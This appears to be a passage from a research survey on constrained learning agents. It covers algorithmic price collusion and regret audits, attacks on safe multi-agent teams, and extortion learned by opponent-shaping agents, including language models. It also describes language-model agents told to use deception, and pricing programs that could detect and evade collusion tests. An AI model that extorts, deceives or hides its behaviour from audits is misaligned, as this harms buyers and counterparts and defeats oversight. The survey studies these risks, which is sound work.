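Two Steady sellers charge 3 in every period, and so do two Trigger sellers. A constraint limits the expected total cost J_C, which counts costs only for states and actions that occur. Both pairs go through the same states and take the same actions, so they have the same J_C under any cost function.

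The policies differ in what happens if a rival cuts its price. Against a Steady seller, a rival can charge 2 and earn 15 in every period, and the buyers pay 2. Against a Trigger seller, a patient rival earns more by staying at 3. The Trigger policy therefore harms buyers by deterring the price cut, even though it never has to retaliate.

A rule about single actions does not help either, because the threatened action is to charge 2, the competitive price, which benefits buyers. A path penalty like the one Li and Shi used for language-model agents would not penalise it.

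A constraint can still limit the buyers' loss. A designer could count 10 against the sellers whenever both prices are 3, and a strict enough limit on this count would force the price down. This amounts to a price cap, and it requires the designer to know the competitive price. It would treat Steady and Trigger sellers alike, although only the Trigger seller prevents its rival from competing. Without knowing the sellers' costs, a designer who sees two prices of 3 cannot tell whether the sellers are using threats, have failed to notice a profitable price cut, or need to charge 3 to cover their costs.

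### Rules that depend on history

One possible reply is to let the rule depend on past behaviour. Chatterji and Acar did this in a stag hunt, a game in which two players earn most by hunting a stag together, but either can safely catch a hare alone. They wanted each agent to choose the stag 60% of the time. No single choice can break such a rule, so the shield used the agent's last 50 actions to discourage whichever choice had a frequency furthest from its target. The agents chose the stag 58% of the time, while unshielded agents almost always chose the hare.

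A pricing rule could similarly forbid a seller to lower its price for a certain number of periods after a rival's cut. If the ban lasts k periods, the seller that cuts first earns 15 for k + 1 periods before its rival can respond. The threat then works only if

γᵏ⁺¹ ≥ 1/3

A ban of one period raises the required discount factor from 0.33 to 0.58. For sellers with a discount factor of 0.95, the ban would have to last 21 periods before the threat stopped working.

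During those 21 periods, the seller that kept to 3 would sell nothing. The rule would also stop it from matching a rival that had cut its price for ordinary reasons, such as cheaper materials. A competitive seller also charges 2 in reply to 2, so a single response doesn't show whether the seller is punishing its rival.

Courts have faced the same difficulty with human sellers. In a 1988 opinion, Judge Breyer called it "close to impossible to devise a judicially enforceable remedy" for sellers who anticipate one another's reactions (quoted in Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*).

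### Tests of whole policies

Forcing a price cut in a simulator would immediately distinguish a Steady seller from a Trigger seller, and Sethi's proposal for courts relies on tests like this.

Real pricing programs are much harder to test. They may take in many kinds of market data, and Hartline and colleagues argue that testers could try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. The real market may also differ from the simulated one. A firm could hide collusion from the test, as Volkswagen hid high emissions by programming its cars to detect emissions tests. Even a clear response can be hard to interpret, as the dispute over Calvano and colleagues' forced price cut showed.

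Records of past behaviour are no substitute, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso pointed out for sales data. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can infer about an agent's choices in a new situation, assuming the agent makes the best choice according to its own model of the world. In one example, a medical agent has correctly learned how two treatments affect ordinary patients. Doctors then want to use the agent for people whose blood pressure another drug has artificially fixed. Two internal models fit everything the observer has seen, but the agent would choose the first treatment for these patients under one model and the second under the other.

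Bellot and colleagues derive a condition under which past behaviour is enough to rule out at least one choice in the new situation. When the condition fails, as in the medical example, the observer can't exclude anything. Testing an agent directly avoids the problem, but only for the situations testers think to include.

### Regret as a test of collusion

Hartline and colleagues propose a definition based on checking the sales data for a sign of collusion, which is that a seller repeatedly passes up a profitable price cut. This doesn't require anyone to predict the seller's responses.

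For every price the seller has used, the auditor asks whether some other price would have earned more in the same periods. A rule σ that replaces each old price with a new one, such as "charge 2 whenever you charged 3", gives an average gain of

(1/T) Σₜ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)]

where pₜ is the price in period t, uₜ is the profit that each price would have earned in that period, and T is the number of periods. The seller's calibrated regret is this gain under the best possible rule σ. Hartline and colleagues call a seller non-collusive if its calibrated regret shrinks towards zero as the number of periods grows.

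When both sellers charge 3 in the two-price market, each earns 12.5 but could have earned 15 by charging 2, so each has a regret of 2.5 per period. If both charge 2, their regret is zero, because a seller that switched to 3 would sell nothing.

The calculation keeps the rival's price in each period fixed, so by design it ignores any later retaliation. A seller that stays at 3 only because it fears a price war still has a regret of 2.5. Another measure, policy regret, accounts for the rival's reactions, and under it a patient seller facing a Trigger rival has no regret. For this reason, Hartline and colleagues consider algorithms that minimise policy regret unsuitable for pricing.

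If every seller's calibrated regret vanishes, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium of the one-off market. With unit costs of 0.5, the only such equilibrium in the two-price market is for both sellers to charge 2. Some existing algorithms achieve vanishing calibrated regret whatever the other sellers do, so a designer can choose one instead of adding a constraint to another learning method. But the guarantee applies only in the long run, and buyers may still pay high prices while the sellers learn.

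The auditor checks each price separately because a weaker measure, external regret, can miss collusion. External regret measures only whether one fixed price would have earned the seller more than the prices it actually charged. Hartline and colleagues give an example with two sellers. Competition would lead them to charge about 0.50 and 0.55, but both charge 0.66. One of them can also recognise buyers who are unwilling to pay much, and charges them 0.30. No single price would have earned that seller more, so it has no external regret. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 each time it charged 0.66, so its calibrated regret is positive.

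**Costs that the auditor doesn't know.** The auditor needs only a range for the seller's unit cost, and a seller passes if its regret is low for some cost in that range. In the two-price market, a seller with unit cost c that undercuts a price of 3 gains

10(2 − c) − 5(3 − c) = 5 − 5c

The gain is positive if c is below 1. At a cost of 2.4, the gain is −7, so the audit correctly passes a seller that charges 3. The shield would have blocked that seller. But if the auditor knows only that the cost is between 0.5 and 1.2, a colluding seller with a true cost of 0.5 also passes, because its prices would be reasonable for a seller with a cost of 1.

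In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) audited simulated Q-learning sellers that had settled on high prices. The audit measured high regret when it used a narrow and accurate range of costs, but low regret when the range extended far above the true cost. They suggest that regulators investigate what costs are reasonable in each industry.

A seller's sales at a price of 3 don't directly show how much it would have sold at 2. The 2024 audit therefore required sellers to give every price some chance of being used, so that an auditor could estimate the missing sales by giving more weight to rare prices. If a seller charges 2 in 5% of periods, each of those periods counts 20 times. The 2025 version drops this requirement but uses the highest regret consistent with the data. A seller that never tries a price may fail the audit because it can't show that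 the price would have been unprofitable.

Both versions give sellers a reason to keep experimenting. That experimenting may help buyers, since Wu and Zeevi found that continued independent price changes led their simulated sellers to compete. A safety rule that banned unprofitable trial prices would make the audit harder to pass.

A seller can have low regret while its buyers do badly. For example, a monopolist that charges the most profitable price has no regret. A seller with unit costs of 2.4 that charges 2 has high regret, though its customers get a low price. Hartline and colleagues accept that some sellers who fail the low-regret standard may not be colluding, but they think the standard is fair because good algorithms can meet it.

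### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that even a successful ban on threats would not guarantee competitive prices. As in the market Hartline discusses, one seller learns and the other can draw its prices from a fixed distribution, so it cannot make threats. The first seller commits to a learning algorithm with vanishing external regret, and high prices follow if the second earns at least as much as it would by choosing prices at random.

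The two-price market is too simple for this to happen, because charging 2 is always the better reply. Suppose instead that the sellers have no costs, can charge any whole number from 1 to 10, and again compete for ten buyers. If both charge the same price above 2, either can earn more by undercutting the other, so competition should bring the price down to 1 or 2.

Now suppose the second seller charges 10 in a random 40% of periods and 4 in the rest, whatever its rival does. The first seller gradually learns to charge 9, its best reply. It then sells to all ten buyers in 40% of periods and earns 36 per period on average. Charging 3 would win every buyer in every period but earn only 30. The second seller makes sales only when it charges 4, and earns 24 per period on average. At the competitive prices, neither would have earned more than 10. The buyers pay 6 on average.

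Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that both sellers in their model earn at least a fixed fraction of what a monopolist would. The fraction they can prove is small, but their numerical results suggest prices are at least 74% of the monopoly price. They also show that such a pair of algorithms can be a Nash equilibrium, so neither seller would gain by switching to a different one. This holds even if the first seller uses an algorithm with vanishing calibrated regret, the kind Hartline and colleagues recommend.

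The audit would still catch the second seller. In the example, the first seller always charges 9, so the second could have earned 80 in every period by charging 8. It earns 24 on average, so its regret is 56. It accepts the lower profit because the first seller would soon learn to undercut 8 as well. As with the Trigger seller, the audit works because it doesn't account for what the rival would do next.

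External regret would not be a reliable substitute for calibrated regret. Hartline, Wang and Zhang construct a market in which one seller uses a common type of learning algorithm and the other manipulates it into charging high prices. Both sellers earn more than they could at any correlated equilibrium, yet their external regret vanishes. An audit based on external regret would therefore pass both sellers, even though a calibrated regret audit would fail at least one of them.

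Arunachaleswaran and colleagues conclude that the definition of collusion may need to include strategies without threats, but Hartline later disputed this. Whether or not it counts as collusion, the second seller profits from a policy that fails the audit and has no incentive to change it. The first seller can't solve the problem by adopting a better algorithm, so a regulator would have to require every seller to pass the audit.

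## Is an agent bound by constraints easier to exploit?

In the two-price market, a ban on retaliation would help buyers, because the threat of retaliation stops sellers from cutting prices. In other settings, a similar threat protects the agent that makes it. Drivers are less likely to push in front of someone who might refuse to give way, but if a self-driving car always brakes, they can learn to take its turn every time.

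Constraints could make an agent easier to exploit in two ways. They may make its behaviour more predictable, and a rule against hurting others may forbid the retaliation that would make exploitation unprofitable. The evidence about retaliation is much stronger than the evidence about predictability.

### Attacks on teams with safety limits

Agents that share a safety limit rely on one another to stay within it. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) argue in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that this reliance makes them predictable and therefore easier to attack. In their experiments, an attacker interfered with what some team members observed. For each training method, the table gives the attack that raised the safety cost most in a simulated robotic-hand task with six agents, three of them compromised. WCMASAC and HASAC-Lag, like the two methods described earlier,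 train teams under cost limits.

| Training method | Safety cost, without and with attack | Task reward, without and with attack |
|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 66.1 → 129.8 | 526.3 → 537.6 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 0.0 → 21.4 | 618.7 → 626.6 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 → 26.3 | 632.9 → 634.9 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 → 50.1 | 542.7 → 586.4 |

None of these attacks lowered the task reward, so an operator who watched only the reward would have noticed nothing wrong. Zhu and colleagues suggest also comparing the agents' predicted safety cost with the actual cost.

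The proven upper bound on the extra cost from a single attacked step grows with the square of the number of compromised agents, so it is nine times as high for three agents as for one. The bound for a whole episode grows at least as fast. The measured extra costs rose more slowly. With MAPPO-Lagrangian, the extra cost was 8.3 with one compromised agent and 21.4 with three.

Zhu and colleagues attacked only constrained teams, so the experiments can't show that the constraints caused the vulnerability. The agents were also fully cooperative, with one shared reward. Competing agents have less reason to rely on one another, so they may not have this weakness.

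### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, calculated how much one player can take from another that does not retaliate. In their main example, two cooperators score 3 each per round and two defectors score 1 each. If one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator 0.

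A player's surplus is the amount by which its average score exceeds 1, the score for mutual defection. Player X can make its own surplus three times player Y's, whatever Y does. To do this, X only needs to remember the previous round and cooperate with the probabilities in this table.

| Previous round | Chance that X cooperates next | Change from X's previous move | X's surplus minus 3 × Y's surplus |
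|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| X cooperated, Y defected | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| X defected, Y cooperated | 7/26 | 7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The third column counts cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. For example, if X has just cooperated and will cooperate again with probability 11/13, the change is 11/13 − 1 = −4/26.

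In every row, the last column is 26 times the change. X's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever, so the changes average zero over a long game. The last column therefore averages zero too, which means X's surplus is three times Y's. Press and Dyson prove this with a determinant that equals zero, so they call these zero-determinant strategies.

Y can raise its score only by raising X's three times as much. Y's best reply is to cooperate in every round. X then cooperates in 7 out of 11 rounds, and the average scores are 3.73 for X and 1.91 for Y, whereas two players who always cooperated would score 3 each.

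A learner that only follows its own reward will tend to give in. Press and Dyson simulated a harsher version, in which X demanded five times Y's surplus while Y kept making small changes that raised its own score. Every run ended with Y cooperating fully, with X scoring 3.94 and Y scoring 1.59, though they did not prove that this always happens.

Y can instead refuse by defecting until X demands less. Refusing hurts both players, and it works only if X is paying attention and can change its strategy. If a constraint forbids Y from lowering X's score, Y can't refuse, and if X knows this, it has no reason to demand less. If Y is never allowed to defect, X doesn't need a clever strategy, because it can defect every round and score 5 to Y's 0.

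### Do learning agents discover extortion?

In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), Lu, Willi and colleagues introduced M-FOS, which they believe was the first learning algorithm to find an extortion strategy by itself. Opponent shaping means acting partly to influence what an opponent learns. M-FOS treats each complete game as one move in a larger game. The opponent updates its policy between games as usual, and M-FOS chooses its policy for the next game to maximize its total reward over the opponent's whole course of learning.

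In the version of the prisoner's dilemma used to test M-FOS, two cooperators score −1 each and two defectors score −2 each. M-FOS averaged −0.51 against an ordinary learner, which averaged −2.14 and would have done better by always defecting. M-FOS first rewarded cooperation until the opponent had learned to cooperate. It then alternated between extortion and plain defection, exploiting the opponent's delay in adjusting. Against an opponent that could see each new policy in advance and adjust fully to it, M-FOS scored −0.71 with a strategy close to Press and Dyson's.

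Later work found similar behaviour with other algorithms. The agents in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) extorted ordinary learners with policies close to zero-determinant ones. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) reports extortion-like policies in the Coin Game, where two players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's coins.

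Language models can learn to do this too. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained pairs of small Gemma models on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two ordinary learners ended up defecting and earned 1.00 each per round. When one was a shaper, it earned 3.96 and its opponent earned 0.10. The opponent updated its weights after every 20-round game, while the shaper updated only after every five games, so it could learn how its play affected the opponent's learning. The shaper cooperated just enough to keep the opponent cooperating, and then gradually stopped.

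Opponents that started out more cooperative earned slightly less, 0.01 compared with 0.07 for the least cooperative. But in a stag hunt, shaping helped both players, raising their average reward from 1.30 to 3.96.

None of these exploited agents was under a safety constraint. They were easy to exploit because they treated a strategic opponent as a fixed part of the environment, so removing constraints would not by itself protect an agent from extortion. Designing an agent to exploit others doesn't guarantee protection either. *Reactivity and safe learning in multi-agent systems* (2006) analyses an algorithm built to exploit simpler learners and shows that those learners can exploit it.

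### Extortion as a route to cooperation

Agents that can extort one another sometimes end up cooperating. Two M-FOS agents trained together learned something close to tit-for-tat, in which a player copies the other's last move, and scored −1.01 each, almost the full reward for cooperation.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents that played half their games against other learners and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies, without knowing which kind of opponent they faced. The agents learned to work out an opponent's strategy during the game and adapt to it. When the researchers froze one of these agents, a new agent learned to extort it. But when two extortioners trained against each other, each made the other more cooperative.

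Without the varied opponents, or when agents knew whom they were facing, training ended in mutual defection. A ban on extortion during training might therefore remove the pressure that led these agents to cooperate. Weis and colleagues did not test such a ban, and one might still work if designers rewarded cooperation another way.

### What resists extortion?

Tit-for-tat makes the two players' average scores equal. If an extortioner also makes its surplus above 1 three times its opponent's, both surpluses must be zero, so both players end up with a score of 1. *Press-Dyson Analysis of Asynchronous, Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma* (Young, 2017) shows that tit-for-tat is also an efficient defence when the players move in turn.

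By refusing to submit, the defender loses 0.91 per round, but the extortioner loses 2.73. If the extortioner can learn, it has a strong reason to start cooperating, since steady cooperation with tit-for-tat earns each player 3 per round. Advantage alignment worked in a similar way on the selfish learner that Piche and colleagues tested.

Whether a harm constraint permits this defence depends on the default action. If the default is full cooperation, the extortioner would have scored 3.73 per round but gets only 1, so under the measure that Richens and colleagues proposed, the defender causes 2.73 of harm per round. If the default is to defect, the extortioner would have scored 1 anyway, so the measured harm is zero. Designers who choose cooperation as the default because it seems kinder may therefore leave the agent unable to defend itself.

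Extortioners also do badly against one another, because each demands more than the other will give and both defect. *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) shows that in all but very small evolving populations, selection replaces extortioners with generous strategies, which accept the smaller share when cooperation breaks down.

People sometimes refuse to give in to extortion. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) describes an earlier experiment by Hilbe and co-authors in which people cooperated only half as often with extortionate programs as with generous ones, so generosity paid better. The published version of the 2015 paper, *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, reports that extortion paid better when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer.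 Under those conditions, more than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation. One possible reason is that people saw no point in punishing a program that would not change its strategy.

### Cars that refuse to be bullied

A self-driving car that always gives way is a practical example of an agent that can't retaliate. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) tested one in an online game. A human driver and a computer-controlled car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and whichever started closer had the right of way. The human earned 13 cents for crossing, minus 1 cent for every two seconds it took.

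Eighteen people played 20 rounds against a cautious car, which backed off the bridge whenever they drove onto it. Another 37 played against a car that was equally cautious until the human took its turn. In the next round, this car drove onto the bridge and blocked it for about 18 seconds, so the human could earn at most 2 cents. It then became cautious again if the human had cooperated.

About 15% of each group never bullied the car. Among the others, most people who faced the punishing car stopped bullying it after a few rounds, while those who faced the cautious car bullied it much more often. One person who faced the cautious car wrote that it was "completely submissive".

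The punishment never involved a crash. Cooper and colleagues calculated it in a simplified version of the game. They chose the best policy for the car among those that limited the human's payoff to a set maximum, assuming that the human responded as well as possible. In that version, the human earned about 12 cents by going first and about 10 by waiting. Bullying therefore gained the human about 2 cents, while the punishment cost them at least 8, so a milder punishment might also have worked.

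The punishing car also sounded its horn, and without the horn people did not understand why it was blocking them. The experiment didn't test how much of the effect came from the horn alone. On a real road, blocking a bridge would also delay everybody waiting behind the bully.

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, describe how pedestrians who know that a car will always yield can learn to step out every time, until the car makes no progress. In their model, the car sometimes keeps moving, which creates a very small risk of collision or a larger risk of entering the pedestrian's personal space. In tests with a real vehicle and human participants under controlled conditions, the model fitted the pedestrians' behaviour well, and the results suggest that people were avoiding uncomfortable closeness as well as collisions. If so, a car might deter pedestrians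 by coming closer than they like, without a serious risk of hitting them.

Unlimited threats can be disastrous when both sides make them. Lu and colleagues also tested agents on the game of chicken, in which two players drive towards each other and each loses 100 points if neither swerves. Agents trained with LOLA, an older method that anticipates the opponent's next learning step, often drove straight to force the opponent to swerve. When two LOLA agents played each other, they averaged −85.96 points.

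### Few tests against unconstrained opponents

Few experiments directly compare constrained and unconstrained agents as opponents. The closest ones suggest that a constrained agent can still compete well if it learns to play under its constraints.

In *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), two four-legged robots each try to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The robot moving faster towards the other counts as the cause of a collision. Wu and colleagues first trained a safety filter, which works like a shield, against an opponent that tried to force failures. They then trained the robot to play with the filter in place and kept it on afterwards.

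In simulation, this robot won more often than robots trained with eight other safe-learning methods and was the hardest to exploit. Wu and colleagues also tested it on real hardware against a human whose strategies it had not faced in training, and report that it performed well.

There is a proof that a perfect safety filter need not make a robot exploitable. The filter changes only unsafe actions, so every safe strategy remains available during training. If training reaches an equilibrium, no opponent that also stays safe can gain by changing its strategy. The proof doesn't cover an opponent willing to take risks, and real filters are imperfect.

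The eight simulated rivals had all trained with safety methods too. Wu and colleagues estimated exploitability from the strongest opponent they evaluated, but a new attacker trained against the robot might have done better, as one did against KataGo. The rules also helped the robot because a reckless opponent that caused a collision lost the game, whereas a self-driving car gets no such victory when it gives way to avoid a collision.

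Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested restricted agents against unrestricted ones, although the restriction was only a written instruction. Language-model agents wrote programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, and could read their opponents' previous programs before writing new ones. Some agents were told to maximise their score without deceiving or exploiting anyone, some were told only to maximise their score, and some were told to use deception where it helped.

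All three types generally earned most against the restricted agents, so the restriction did make them easier to exploit. But the exploitation was moderate, partly because the restricted agents could still defend themselves. They rarely tried to exploit an opponent, but often wrote code to block its tricks.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the scores to calculate which type would spread in a population where successful types become more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of restricted agents was stable, but a population of deceptive agents was too. In the Coin Game, agents that simply maximised their score displaced both. Simple reciprocal strategies work well in the prisoner's dilemma but are harder to write for a game that involves moving around a grid. A restricted agent may therefore do well only where it can recognise exploitation and respond effectively.

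### Which retaliation should a constraint allow?

A limit on expected cost can still allow retaliation, because an agent seldom has to carry out a threat that works. Suppose a driver bullies the car once in 20 rounds and loses 8 cents when the car blocks the bridge in response. The average harm is 0.4 cents per round, which a modest limit on J_C would allow. A shield that prevents every harmful action would rule out even that one response, so drivers who knew about the shield could bully the car freely.

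A shield could instead permit a limited response, such as blocking the bridge for 18 seconds without touching the other car. Designers would also need to specify what may trigger that response. Cooper and colleagues' car retaliates only when somebody ignores the right of way, which a program can check. In a market, an undercutting seller has usually broken no rule, and its lower price helps buyers. A shield that allowed retaliation only against rule-breaking would let the car defend its turn but prevent a seller from starting a price war.
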